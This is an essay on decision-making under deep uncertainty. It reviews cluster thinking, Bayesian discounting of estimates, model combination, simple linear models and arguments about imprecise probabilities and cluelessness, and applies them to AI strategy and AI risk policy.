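*Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking*, Karnofsky's 2014 essay for GiveWell, names the two approaches. A sequence thinker breaks a decision into questions, makes her best guess at each, and accepts the conclusion that follows. A cluster thinker looks at the decision from several perspectives, such as a calculation, expert opinion and the record of similar projects. She works out which option each perspective supports, and gives more weight to the robust ones, meaning those she would be unlikely to change her mind about if she knew more or thought better. A perspective that isn't robust can have only a limited influence on her choice, however much is at stake.

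Karnofsky's example has two charities. Charity A vaccinates children, and Charity B funds basic research that might make it more likely that humans eventually colonise space. A sequence thinker estimates the lives each saves per dollar and then applies discounts. For A, she takes off 50% because the costs and evidence may be worse than they look, and another 50% for doubts about the organisation, which leaves a quarter of the original figure. For B, she takes off 95% because the calculation is so speculative, 75% for doubts about the organisation, 80% because experts prefer A, and 95% because charities like A have a better record. That leaves

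0.05 × 0.25 × 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.000125

or one part in 8,000. This looks very cautious, but B still wins if its original estimate was more than 2,000 times as high as A's. Estimates of that size are easy to reach when the benefit is a civilisation spread over many stars.

The cluster thinker uses the same facts. The calculation for B counts slightly in B's favour. The calculation for A, the experts, the quality of the organisation and the record of similar charities all favour A, and she trusts them more than the calculation for B. She chooses A without deciding how likely space colonisation is or what it would be worth.

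Karnofsky thinks cluster thinking is better for choosing between given options, partly because one bad guess can ruin a long chain. For example, Hanson argued for cryonics in ten steps, each with a probability between 50% and 80%. If one step's true probability was one in 100,000, or if he left out a step that unlikely, his conclusion was completely wrong. Karnofsky also observes that successful forecasters, such as Nate Silver and the best of Tetlock's political experts, combine several models and worry when one disagrees wildly with the rest. If one part of a forecasting program gives a result ten billion times larger than the others, the most likely explanation is a bug.

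Karnofsky also imagines a drunk person who has just worked out that jumping from a height has a high expected value. Applying a discount for being drunk would not help them, because they would choose the discount with the same impaired judgment. A fixed limit on the weight of strange arguments protects them better, and Karnofsky thinks nearly everyone needs some protection of this kind. Finally, he expects many of a large action's effects to be missing from anyone's list, and he thinks expert opinion and ordinary moral rules often predict these better than a calculation does.

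Karnofsky prefers sequence thinking for discovering ideas, and he believes the world needs more of it. Others can examine an explicit chain of reasoning step by step, and it can lead to true conclusions that convention would have suppressed. He at first resisted arguments about global catastrophic risks because they looked like naive chains of logic, but later found that people had researched them more thoroughly than he had thought. He is also willing to make a limited bet on a new idea that is probably flawed, if the bet helps people test and improve it.

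In the comments, Robert Wiblin imagined a charity that promotes space colonisation. Astronomers believe nothing exists beyond the solar system, and the charity gets the maximum score for possible impact but still loses to one that helps people now. When the astronomers then discover another 10²² stars, its impact score can't rise, so the decision stays the same. Wiblin suspected that cluster thinking fails less often than sequence thinking, but that it fails in the cases that matter most, which could make its average result worse. Karnofsky disagreed because he thought examples like the drunk showed that sequence thinking goes wrong in expectation as well as in most cases.

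Nick Beckstead, who had worked for GiveWell, thought a very uncertain argument should be able to outweigh more certain ones if it was important enough. For example, someone who can imagine how an action might cause a nuclear meltdown should hesitate, even if the only opposing arguments are moderately certain ones about politeness and company policy. Karnofsky replied that robustness only limits how much weight an argument can have. A moderately certain argument can count for a lot if the subject is important, but an extremely uncertain one can count for only a little. This rule is reasonable for choosing charities, where robust arguments are available. In strategy for the Singularity, the stakes are enormous and few arguments are robust, so the conclusion depends mostly on where someone sets the limit, which Karnofsky leaves to judgment.

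### Pulling an estimate towards a prior

A restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars is probably worse than one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Karnofsky used this example in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), and found that BeerAdvocate, a website that ranks beers, had a formula for such cases. It scored a beer with v reviews averaging R as

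(v × R + 10 × 3.66) / (v + 10)

This amounts to adding ten imaginary reviews at 3.66, the average for all beers on the site. Under the same rule, the first restaurant would score 3.97 and the second 4.70.

The imaginary reviews act as a prior, which is what someone believes before seeing the estimate. Most estimates don't come with a number of reviews, so Dario Amodei, later a co-founder of Anthropic, worked out a more general version for Karnofsky. It assumes that the prior and the error in the estimate both follow normal distributions, or bell curves. If the prior has mean m and standard deviation s, and the estimate is x with an error whose standard deviation is e, then

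adjusted mean = (m/s² + x/e²) / (1/s² + 1/e²)

The standard deviation measures how far values typically lie from the mean, so a vague estimate has a large e and gets little weight. Suppose m and s are both 1, and somebody estimates that a project is worth 1,000:

| Standard deviation of the error | Adjusted value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 500.5 |
| 10 | 10.9 |
| 100 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 1.001 |

In the last row, the true value could easily be zero or 2,000, and the estimate changes almost nothing. Making the claim bigger doesn't help if the error grows with it. An estimate of a million with an error of a million gives 1.000001.

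A fixed discount doesn't have this effect. Someone who assumes a 99.99% chance that an estimate is worthless still counts 0.01% of it, so a big enough claim will overcome the discount. Philosophers call the extreme case "Pascal's mugging": a stranger demands $10 and threatens to harm an unimaginable number of people by magic if he doesn't get it. Under Karnofsky's adjustment, a larger threat gives the victim less reason to pay.

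People who compare many options have another reason to adjust their estimates. Suppose ten projects are all worth nothing, and each estimate has an error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the ten estimates will be about 1.5 on average, so whoever picks that project should expect it to fall short of its estimate, even though none of the estimates was biased. This effect is called the optimizer's curse, and Muehlhauser discussed it in *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*. Pulling every estimate towards the right prior removes it. But Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) disputes that this works in practice, because donors often compare their options informally and have no well-founded prior.

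Karnofsky conceded that the choice of prior is hard to justify. BeerAdvocate can calculate the average rating of all its beers, but nobody knows the average good that charities do per dollar, or whether to compare a deworming charity with other deworming charities, with health charities or with charities in general. David Barry, a reader, calculated how much the prior could vary. He supposed that treating one parasitic disease seemed to save a life for $100, and that this result was at the edge of the best 5%. The prior is then about $4,500 per life if the middle 95% of charities differ in cost-effectiveness by a factor of 10,000, but $260 if they differ by a factor of ten. Somebody judging a project meant to influence the Singularity has an even wider choice of comparisons, including research programmes, political campaigns and past attempts to prevent disasters.

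For this reason Karnofsky doesn't use the formula to make decisions. He thinks his intuition draws on more reference classes than he could name, and he prefers stating an intuition openly to relying on a rough formula that omits most of them. Amodei, who had written the mathematics to show that raw estimates mislead, agreed. He compared some explicit calculations of expected value to explaining the Second World War by simulating every elementary particle. Their argument is a good reason to discount vague estimates, but it doesn't establish how large the discount should be.

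The size of the discount also depends on the shape of the prior. Under a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, a value of 1,000 has a probability of less than one in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, so the prior practically rules out such an estimate before anyone makes it. The philosopher Toby Ord objected that in cases like Pascal's mugging the right distribution is neither normal nor log-normal (one in which the logarithm of the value is normally distributed). The discussion of *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* (2013) includes the example of a programme to deflect asteroids, which will almost certainly either do nothing or save the world.

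Suppose that 999 in every 1,000 such programmes are worth 1, and the other is worth 1,000. The average is about 2. If a study then finds evidence that is ten times as likely for a valuable programme as for an ordinary one, the chance that this programme is valuable rises from 0.1% to about 1%, and its expected value rises to about 11. With the normal prior, the same evidence would have had no noticeable effect. Karnofsky still thought a normal or log-normal distribution was more reasonable for extinction risks than Ord did, and said most of his argument didn't depend on the choice. With the prior in the example, there is still reason to prefer precise estimates to vague ones, but no longer reason to dismiss vague claims of enormous value almost entirely.

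### Combining several models

Yudkowsky complained that people who forecast from similar past cases each choose different cases and get different answers, which he called "reference class tennis". On unprecedented questions, he preferred to picture the causes directly and draw only loose conclusions. Hanson thought such questions were the worst place to try new theories, because theories about them are easy to invent and hard to check. He relied on categories that had already proved useful on familiar subjects.

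Muehlhauser's *Model Combination and Adjustment* (2013) recommends using several reference classes at once. A visitor choosing a restaurant in San Francisco might combine online reviews, a friend's opinion and her own usual preference for Asian food, giving most weight to whichever has best predicted her enjoyment in the past. She then adjusts the result for anything specific she knows about the case. If she has just eaten a fruit containing miraculin, a molecule that makes sour food taste sweet for about an hour, none of her earlier evidence applies until the effect wears off.

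Muehlhauser's example of successful causal reasoning was the speed of computer processors, which rose for decades and then stopped rising in about 2004 for reasons of power and heat that engineers understood. After one reader suspected hindsight, a researcher helping Muehlhauser checked the industry's published roadmaps and reported that the industry had identified the main problem, leaking electric current, well in advance and with accurate dates. But he found nobody who had predicted that speeds would stop rising, and the roadmaps of 2001 to 2005 still projected much faster chips, though the industry described these figures as targets. Engineers can therefore know exactly what an obstacle is without knowing whether somebody will find a way round it. The same difficulty affects forecasts that AI progress will run out of data or electricity.

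The diner can weight her sources because she has eaten many meals, while nobody has a comparable record for perspectives on the Singularity. Even with good weights, the method of combination matters. Beckstead tested Karnofsky's formula on two models. One values an action at 1,000 with a standard deviation of 10, and the other at 10,000 with a standard deviation of 100. Without a separate prior, the formula gives

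(1,000/10² + 10,000/100²) / (1/10² + 1/100²) ≈ 1,089

Karnofsky defended this because the first model is much more precise. But 1,089 is about nine standard deviations from the first estimate and 89 from the second, so it is almost certainly wrong if either model is right. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician, drew the more natural conclusion that one of the models is badly mistaken. If each model is equally likely to be right, the expected value is 5,500, and it would be worth finding the mistake before acting.

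Cotton-Barratt pointed out that neither way of combining models is quite right, since one assumes that exactly one model is true and the other assumes that they all give independent information. Two slight variants of the same model give hardly more information than one, but a formula that assumes independence counts them as two separate sources. Karnofsky admitted that GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty*, his attempt to formalize cluster thinking, assumed independence and so exaggerated the benefit of extra models.

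Cotton-Barratt also noticed that *Worked example of the framework used in "Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty"* (Karnofsky 2014) reported medians but called them expected values. Karnofsky added a disclaimer and calculated the means, which were so much higher that even the pessimistic models implied a very large expected value. He said the general pattern was the same, but the means in this example don't much support caution.

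Machine learning researchers can test such methods. Kristine Monteith and colleagues, whose 2011 paper Muehlhauser cites, asked why the standard Bayesian average of several models often performs worse than cruder methods. They traced the problem to the assumption that only one model is correct, and got better results by averaging over combinations of models. Strategists can't run such tests, but their perspectives may conflict less often than one would expect. A commenter under *Making decisions using multiple worldviews* observed that most worldviews support strong predictions about a few things and none about the rest, so on many questions only one of them is much help.

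### How weak arguments add up

Jonah Sinick, a mathematician who had worked for GiveWell, used to look for a single strong argument for or against giving money to reduce AI risk. His opinion kept changing, because he had to rethink the whole argument with every new piece of evidence. He noticed that people whose views held up better than his relied on many separate arguments, each of which seemed too weak to mention. He recommends their approach in *Many weak arguments vs. one relatively strong argument* (2013).

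Sinick's example is the claim that studying a quantitative subject raises a person's earnings. He gives six arguments for it, including the high average pay of engineers, the skills that banks and software companies want, and conventional wisdom. Each has an obvious reply. For instance, engineers might earn as much without their degrees because they were more able to begin with. But someone who rejects the claim needs all six replies to succeed. If each reply independently has a 50% chance of succeeding, the chance that all six do is 0.5⁶, or about 1.5%. Some of the replies overlap, so Sinick puts his confidence in the claim at only about 90%.

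This calculation assumes that any one surviving argument would establish the claim, which is a lot to ask of a weak argument. Log odds give a more careful version. The strength of an argument is the likelihood ratio, or how many times as probable the evidence is if the claim is true as if it is false. When arguments are independent,

log₂(new odds) = log₂(old odds) + log₂(ratio 1) + log₂(ratio 2) + …

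Even odds have a logarithm of 0 in base 2, and evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2 adds 1. Six such arguments raise the odds to 2⁶, or 64 to 1, which is a probability of 98.5%. Two equally strong arguments on the other side would subtract 2 from the logarithm and leave odds of 16 to 1, or 94%.

The formula works only if the arguments are independent, given the truth or falsity of the claim. Sinick thought shared causes were the main danger, and in the comments he gave the example of an investor considering a start-up. The sector is growing, her colleagues like it, the project looks good to her, and talented people are joining. All four may be true only because the sector is in a bubble.

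An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose good and bad investments are equally common, and each of the four signs appears independently in 80% of good investments. Of the bad investments, 30% are in a bubble and show all four signs, while each sign appears in only one in seven of the rest. Each sign is then twice as common among good investments (80%) as among bad ones (40%). An investor who saw all four and treated them as independent would multiply the odds by 2⁴ and be 94% confident that the investment was good. But all four appear together in 0.8⁴, or 41%, of good investments and in 30% of bad ones, so her confidence should be only 58%. That is lower than the 67% justified by seeing one sign without checking the others, because finding all four suggests a bubble.

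Several arguments about AI can be wrong for the same reason. Three arguments for an abrupt takeoff may all assume that more research effort brings proportionally more progress, and ten experts may have learned that assumption from the same book. A Bayesian network would represent the shared assumption as its own variable, but drawing one means building the single model that the strategist had hoped to avoid.

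She may also have collected the arguments unevenly. A reader objected that people can easily think of weak arguments for the side they already favour and ignore those for the other side. In *Some clarifications concerning my many weak arguments*, Sinick accepted this as a weakness, though he thought it a smaller problem than it first appears. Beckstead similarly worried that someone using cluster thinking with ten arguments can always dismiss the loss of one, and he advised rechecking the other nine whenever one fails.

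Audiences may also combine arguments badly. A commenter under *Important fact about how people evaluate sets of arguments* suggested that the perceived strength of a case depends partly on its strongest argument, partly on the total strength of its arguments and partly on their average strength. If the average matters, adding a weak but valid argument can make a case less persuasive, even though it should make it slightly more persuasive. A writer who wants to convince people then has a reason to leave out evidence that a careful reader would need.

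### Simple formulas and expert judgment

Psychologists have tested how well people weigh separate pieces of information. In 1954, Paul Meehl reviewed studies that compared clinicians' predictions with those of statistical formulas. Decades later, *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, by Grove and Meehl, covered 136 studies, in which the formulas were almost always at least as accurate as people. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, by Grove, Zald and colleagues, found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas did substantially better in 33–47% of the studies and people in 6–16%, and the two were about equally good in many of the others.

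Researchers usually find the weights in such a formula by fitting it to past cases, which takes at least 15 to 20 cases for each predictor. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, showed that much cruder formulas also work. He put every predictor on the same scale, so that one standard deviation counted as one unit, and added them up with equal weights. The table gives the correlation between predictions and outcomes, where 1 would be perfect:

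| Outcome | Average judge | Equal weights | Fitted weights, on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis of neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Illinois students' grades, judged by students there | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades, judged by students in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Oregon professors' later ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

The judges in the last row were an admissions committee, and Dawes could measure the committee's accuracy on only 23 of the 111 students. Dawes reported in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* that even random weights usually beat the judges, as long as each predictor counted in the right direction.

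Exact weights matter little because different weights produce similar rankings. If X and Y are unrelated and on the same scale, X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.8. Dawes concluded that people are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining what they find. In one study, doctors examined tissue from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded several features and then rated the overall severity. Their ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula based on the recorded features did.

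Dawes's best-known formula predicts whether a couple is happy by subtracting their rate of arguments from their rate of lovemaking. Of 30 happy couples, 28 made love more often than they argued, and all 12 unhappy couples argued more often than they made love. One woman who did the count decided to get divorced, and Harford (2026), in *The surprising power of simple predictions*, warns that counting can influence people's answers if the researcher asks about happiness afterwards.

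Psychologists could say that the formulas in these studies were better because they eventually learned the students' grades and the patients' dates of death. Dawes proposed adding up test scores, grades and references even to predict success over a whole career, which nobody could measure in time. His reason was that experts knew each of these was a good sign. When critics said that judges might do better at predicting distant outcomes, he answered that nobody had produced an example.

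Getting the directions right is harder to do without. Suppose four unrelated predictors each have a correlation of 0.3 with the outcome. Added with equal weights, they have a correlation of

4 × 0.3 / √4 = 0.6

If one sign is wrong, the correlation falls to 0.3, and if two are wrong, it falls to zero. In strategy, people often disagree about the sign. Bostrom put a question mark beside economic growth, and his ladder of arguments about nanotechnology reversed the recommendation at nearly every step. A sign may also depend on circumstances, which a simple sum can't represent. For example, faster hardware could be good when a careful developer leads but bad when a careless one does.

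Dawes describes one policy dispute in which the parties did agree on the signs. In 1974, the Denver police wanted to replace their standard bullets with hollow-point ones, and civil liberties groups objected. The psychologists Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman asked policymakers what a bullet should do, and identified three criteria: stopping an attacker, avoiding serious injury and not endangering bystanders. Ballistics experts rated the available bullets on each. The policymakers couldn't agree on weights, so Hammond and Adelman weighted the criteria equally. They found a bullet that was better than the standard one on all three criteria and would cause less injury than the one the police wanted. The city council and all the other parties accepted it.

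Agreement does not show that equal weights were correct, but here they didn't need to be. All but eight bullets were clearly inferior to some other bullet, and any weights would have selected one of those eight. A funder comparing twenty AI safety research projects could use the same procedure, scoring each on features everybody agrees are good, such as the team's record and the quality of its plan. The procedure would help much less in deciding whether to speed up or slow down AI, because experts can't yet rate the effects of those options as they could rate the effects of bullets.

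### Agreeing on a direction

Some recommendations don't require people to agree on values or weights. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, a later version of their 2016 working paper, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) look for policy changes that people with very different starting points should all support. They call this a "vector field" approach. A vector field assigns an arrow to every point in a space, as a wind map does. Here the points are political and moral positions, and each arrow shows how someone who holds that position should change it if superintelligence is coming.

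Suppose a person now gives economic equality an importance of X. In the circumstances Y that superintelligence would bring, she should give it an importance of f_Y(X). In the simplest case, f_Y adds the same amount for everyone, so a socialist and a libertarian should both care more about equality than they do today, though they would still disagree about how much it matters. The function can also be more complicated, since some kinds of inequality might stop mattering while others became more important.

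The approach is useful only if f has a simple pattern. If superintelligence affected every ideology differently, f would be a lookup table with a separate entry for each, and analysts would have to argue for one set of values or work through them one at a time. Bostrom and his co-authors think there are some patterns, and they group the resulting recommendations under efficiency, allocation, population and process.

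Under efficiency, the paper recommends giving more weight to avoiding destruction by AI, because the risk would not be very small and almost every ideology needs people to survive. It also recommends improving global coordination, since competing developers may cut back on safety and new technologies could make it easy to destroy humanity. The paper excludes changes that only look like a common direction. If superintelligence gave A more reason to attack B, and B more reason to attack A, "attack each other more" would fit the pattern, but neither would want that policy.

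Governments can act on such recommendations without ranking all possible futures. Suppose one spends 2% of its AI research budget on safety and another spends 20%. Both could agree to spend more without settling what the right share is. But the recommendations don't specify how large the change should be, so neither government can tell when it has done enough. The recommendations also apply only if superintelligence is coming, which the paper assumes without arguing for it. A government that gives it a 10% chance must still decide how far to change its policy now.

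The arrows can also conflict. Bostrom and colleagues want humanity to reach its full potential eventually, but they also want progress to come soon enough to benefit people now alive. They say the relative weight of these aims depends on each actor's values. In the timing models, choosing between waiting nine and a half years and waiting 39 meant choosing between the same two aims.

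## Choosing without precise probabilities

Advisers may be unable to say why the probability that alignment is hard should be 40% instead of 30% or 50%, though they would all reject 1% and 99%. An imprecise probability represents this kind of belief with a range or set of probabilities instead of one number. Each probability in the range gives an action a different expected value, so the action has a range of expected values.

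### When the ranking depends on the probability

A government can limit the size of AI training runs or leave them unlimited. Suppose, with invented figures, that limits give a 70% chance of a good outcome if alignment is hard and 85% if it is easy, since slowing down has dangers of its own. Without limits, the chances are 50% and 95%. If a good outcome has value 1, any other has value 0, and p is the probability that alignment is hard, then

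EV(limits) = 0.85 − 0.15p

EV(no limits) = 0.95 − 0.45p

The advisers can rule out values of p below 20% and above 60%, but they have no grounds for choosing between the values inside that range.

| | p = 20% | p = 33⅓% | p = 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| No limits | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.68 |

Decision theorists have proposed several rules for such cases:

| Rule | What it says | Result here |
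|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Choose the option whose lowest expected value is highest | Limits |
| Maximax | Choose the option whose highest expected value is highest | No limits |
| Hurwicz | Average each option's lowest and highest values, using a chosen weight | No limits, if the highest value gets more than two-thirds of the weight |
| Maximality | Permit an option unless some other option is better at every probability in the range | Either |
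| E-admissibility | Permit an option only if it is best at some probability in the range | Either |

Maximin in effect lets the most pessimistic adviser decide. Maximality avoids that but often fails to rank the options, and slightly improving one of them doesn't help. If better drafting made the limits worth 0.01 more at every probability, they would still be worth less than the alternative at 20%. Such options therefore behave like the incomparable futures in the small-improvement argument.

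The philosopher Adam Elga argued in 2010 that rational people need precise probabilities. Suppose someone's credence in rain ranges from 10% to 80%. One bet costs her $10 if it rains and pays $15 if it doesn't, and a second bet does the reverse. The lowest expected value is −$5 for the first bet and −$7.50 for the second. If she follows maximin, judging each bet by its lowest expected value, she turns both down, although together they would earn her $5 whatever the weather. Sahlin and Weirich defend maximin against this objection in *Unsharp sharpness*. If she knows that both bets are coming, she can at least compare whole plans, and taking both is worth $5 at every probability in her range.

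### Outcomes nobody has thought of

The example assumes that the government knows what could happen and is unsure only how likely each outcome is. In a series of essays in 2025, the researcher Anthony DiGiovanni considered people who know less than that. He wrote for effective altruists, who use evidence to work out how to do the most good, and especially for those who care impartially about everyone their actions might affect, however distant in space or time.

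His argument begins with unawareness, which means not having thought of some outcomes or understanding them only coarsely. Calculating an expected value requires outcomes specific enough to have a value, but "a misaligned AI takes over" covers an enormous number of futures, some far worse than others. The outcomes people haven't thought of all fall into a "catch-all."

DiGiovanni thinks intuition can allow for all this precisely enough if we understand in depth the mechanisms that produce the consequences and have a record of consistent success with similar problems. Nobody worries that an unknown mechanism will make a sandwich fatal, because people understand sandwiches and have eaten many. But we have no experience of superintelligent AI or of civilisations spread across space. DiGiovanni adds that a short timescale doesn't remove the difficulty, because if AI compresses a century of change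 into ten years, predicting those ten years may be as hard as predicting the twentieth century was in 1900.

The next step is to model the unawareness explicitly. For each coarse outcome, the strategist lists more specific versions, gives each a value, and calculates expected values with every probability distribution that her evidence leaves open. DiGiovanni expects the resulting ranges to be very wide, because she has little evidence about the catch-all and because the ideas people have are a biased sample, since people notice what interests them and what their friends discuss. He applies the maximality rule, under which one strategy is better than another only if it has a higher expected value under every distribution. He doubts that any realistic pair of strategies passes this test and concludes that we have no justification for preferring one strategy to another based on their total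 impartial consequences.

This doesn't mean all strategies are equally good, or that nothing matters. DiGiovanni thinks people can still choose on other grounds, such as honesty or care for those close to them. In *Should you go with your best guess?*, he concedes that maximality permits a very wide variety of actions, but attributes this to the enormous ambition of impartial consequentialism rather than to maximality itself.

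DiGiovanni argues that we have reasons to expect the unknown effects to favour each side, but we can't tell how those reasons balance. The argument is a reply to the obvious objection that the effects should cancel out because we have no reason to expect them to favour one side. Suppose someone who supports welfare protections for AI systems realises that public sympathy for AI might help a misaligned system take power. This discovery should change what she expects of the effects she hasn't yet discovered, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if her new expectation were exactly zero.

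He also rejects Muehlhauser's 2012 answer, that early policies should produce information, as a general solution, because research changes which strategies people notice and might lead them to attempt something worse than they otherwise would have. This is the least persuasive part of his case. Research has side effects, but treating them as comparable to its benefits requires a view about their likely size, and pointing out that research might backfire doesn't provide one.

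### Why good forecasters don't settle the matter

Forecasters beat chance in geopolitics, which is also complicated, without listing every way a war might end. DiGiovanni accepts this and agrees that human judgment is more precise than one might expect. But he thinks wars depend on fairly familiar social forces, while the effect of an AI law on the far future may depend on completely different kinds of mechanisms. Skill at forecasting variations on known mechanisms is therefore weak evidence of skill at forecasting the effects of unknown ones.

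He also notes that superforecasters' estimates of AI risk still differ by several orders of magnitude after long debate. He would expect them to agree more closely if they could account precisely for all the important mechanisms.

Strategists also need forecasts of an action's effects, and almost nobody has scored such forecasts for accuracy. To judge a campaign for a safety test, they must compare the probability that the campaign prevents an AI takeover with the probability that it causes one. Both are tiny, and DiGiovanni knows of no evidence that anyone can predict such rare effects precisely. This is his strongest point about forecasters, and it applies even if we ignore distant galaxies and outcomes nobody has imagined.

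### Early publicity about AI risk

DiGiovanni supports his pessimism with cases in which a new consideration reversed an earlier conclusion. One concerns the people who first warned the public that advanced AI might destroy humanity. Their work seemed clearly good, because nobody studies or regulates a danger they haven't heard of. But the warnings may also have helped inspire people to found companies to build such AI, and added to the excitement about AI that acts on its own. They also put many stories of misaligned AI into the text that developers train their models on. If capabilities are easier to advance than safety, and attract more people, these effects could outweigh the benefits.

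To use invented figures, suppose the publicity lowered the risk of catastrophe by 1 to 3 percentage points by attracting safety researchers, and raised it by 0.5 to 4 points by encouraging developers. The net effect is then between a fall of 2.5 points and a rise of 3, so someone who is certain that catastrophe is bad could still not know whether the publicity was good. The range also covers only the effects that people have noticed so far.

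His other examples come from several fields:

- Telling people that farm animals are intelligent seems kind, but if they replace large intelligent animals with many more small ones, total suffering may rise.
- Faster technological progress has mostly been good for humans, but it now also leaves less time to make AI safe.
- Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill imagine medieval altruists who wanted to benefit the distant future. They might have spread Christianity by force, unaware that science would matter far more.

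In *AMA*, a question-and-answer session with DiGiovanni in July 2026, a participant disputed the publicity example. He guessed that most people involved in the early warnings had always thought the warnings might do harm. In 2011 Bostrom had called the danger of drawing attention to a harmful technology an "attention hazard", and in 2015 someone had told the participant that MIRI did more harm than good for that reason. He argued that people had therefore misjudged a risk they knew about rather than been unaware of it. He added that effective altruists had discovered few large considerations since about 2016 and had mostly made the older ones more precise.

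DiGiovanni replied that people had known only in general terms that publicity might backfire, and gave this too little weight because they couldn't picture how. He also thought that moving from a wide range centred on benefit to one centred on harm was some evidence that the first judgment had been fragile. He offered the case of small animals as a clearer reversal.

The history supports the participant on the narrow point, since people in the 2012 debate already had a similar worry about open research on Friendly AI. It is also not settled that the publicity did harm, since companies might have pursued advanced AI without it. So in this example, the judgment moved from "good" to "unclear" because people had underestimated a known effect. That is a good reason to widen one's ranges, but it is weaker evidence that an unknown consideration will overturn today's conclusions.

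### The case for a best guess

In August 2026, the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, held an essay competition for critiques of the argument. The forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026) collects the selected entries. Aldred and Tremlett's *Results* (2026) reports that the competition attracted 76 essays. The judges, who included DiGiovanni, withheld an additional prize of up to $50,000 because no essay had changed their minds significantly.

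Michael Dickens defended acting as if one had precise probabilities. He argued that unawareness concerns what lies outside a person's model, so nobody can show that it is smaller for decisions about lunch than for decisions about the far future. If people may trust their judgment about lunch without such a proof, he reasoned, they may also trust it about AI. He saw forecasting as a continuum from dice through geopolitics to the distant future, with no point at which estimates become worthless. He added that mathematicians often judge correctly that a conjecture is true before anyone can prove it, so people can have good reasons they cannot state.

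DiGiovanni agrees that the difference is one of degree, and says he doesn't demand a formal justification, only more reason for one verdict than for its opposite. With a sandwich, every sensible way of filling in the missing details gives the same answer, while with AI strategy, equally sensible ways give opposite answers. Other people eventually prove or refute many of the mathematicians' conjectures, which provides a record of how good their intuitions are. Judgments about the total effect of an AI policy have no such record, so the comparison with mathematicians gives them little support.

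The two sides also disagree about whether a small piece of evidence should settle a choice. Suppose there are strong but conflicting signs about which of two heaps of objects is lighter, and a breeze then blows a little dust from heap B to heap A. Someone whose credence was exactly 50% should now bet that B is lighter. If their credence instead ranged from 20% to 80%, the dust shifts the range slightly but still doesn't tell them which way to bet. People who use a precise best guess can always reach an answer, but that answer may be arbitrary if their starting figure was.

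Another reply treats the best guess as a wager. If the argument is wrong, the strategy that looks best probably is best, and if it is right, no alternative is better, so one may as well follow the best guess. DiGiovanni objects that indeterminate effects are not zero effects, so the chance that the guess is sound is just one more consideration among many that nobody can weigh against each other. He also points out that someone who accepts the argument can consult their other values, which a doubtful impartial estimate should not obviously outrank. The wager is more persuasive for people whose other values don't favour any of the options, as may often be the case when choosing between two AI policies.

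*The Learning Trap* simulated agents with precise and imprecise beliefs. In one of its models, an agent that explores unfamiliar options for long enough, and then uses what it has learned, does better than one that keeps to familiar options. DiGiovanni agreed that this holds for some length of time, but said nobody knows how much time humanity has before an irreversible event.

### Where trust should stop

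Jim Buhler wrote a short story about a train heading for "Arbitraryland", where people's preferences about the world as a whole are no better justified than the opposite ones. Passengers must get off before the border, but nobody knows where it is. At the first stop, nearly everyone on the train is confident that one shouldn't press a button that would certainly make humanity vanish.

At later stops, the passengers consider whether to prevent an attack by a superintelligence that wants to kill everyone, then by a group of bioengineers, and then by a group of nuclear powers. Each attacker is less likely to succeed than the last. If an attack fails, the survivors may be better prepared for future dangers, and preventing the attack would lose that benefit. Eventually the train reaches choices that people really face, such as whether to persuade the US government to take nuclear risks more seriously.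 Buhler's main character gets off well before that, but she can't say exactly where or why.

The story refutes only the claim that nobody could ever justify an impartial preference, a claim DiGiovanni didn't intend. It leaves open whether every realistic choice lies beyond the border. DiGiovanni tests whether a comparison depends on arbitrary decisions about how to fill in a coarse picture. He admits that the ends of a range are arbitrary too, but says that a single number adds arbitrariness that the evidence doesn't require. That is a fair defence of ranges, but the conclusion that no two real strategies are comparable depends on how wide the ranges are, which he decides by judgment. Someone somewhat less pessimistic could accept his whole method and still rank some strategies.

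*Unawareness as a computational constraint* (West, 2026) treats unawareness as a lack of thinking time. A person may know the relevant facts without having worked out everything they imply, which makes her unawareness a form of logical uncertainty. On this model, she can estimate how much she is missing and keep deliberating until the rest is unlikely to matter. This could work where the facts are known and the reasoning is long, but it helps less with facts that nobody has yet, such as how a future AI system will behave.

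### Preferences that don't rest on expected value

According to DiGiovanni, someone who prefers A to B on impartial grounds should expect that an ideally rational version of herself, able to add up every consequence, would give A the higher expected value. Several entrants rejected this. One compared the altruist to a weak chess player who can't guess what a grandmaster would do but has a good reason to defend her king. DiGiovanni replied that he uses "expect" loosely and doesn't deny that people have reasons, but that they need to show that the reasons for an action outweigh the reasons against it. The chess player can do this more easily than the altruist, because people who defend their kings win more games.

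The philosopher Nicholaos Jones questioned what impartiality demands. Lawyers call a judge impartial if she is competent, diligent and free from bias, without asking her to consider every possible consequence of a verdict. An altruist could meet that standard while comparing only a limited set of consequences. But someone who chooses a strategy because it will benefit billions of future people can't leave out its other effects on them just because those effects are hard to estimate.

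"Bracketing" is a proposal to decide only on the consequences one can judge, and to leave out the others on principle. The version that shared second place in the competition considers which action is better for each affected person, and ignores the people for whom there is no answer. DiGiovanni welcomed the attempt but doubted that it would guide anyone in practice. Even a donation that prevents malaria is probably good for some people in the far future and bad for others, and the balance between them is as unclear as it was without bracketing.

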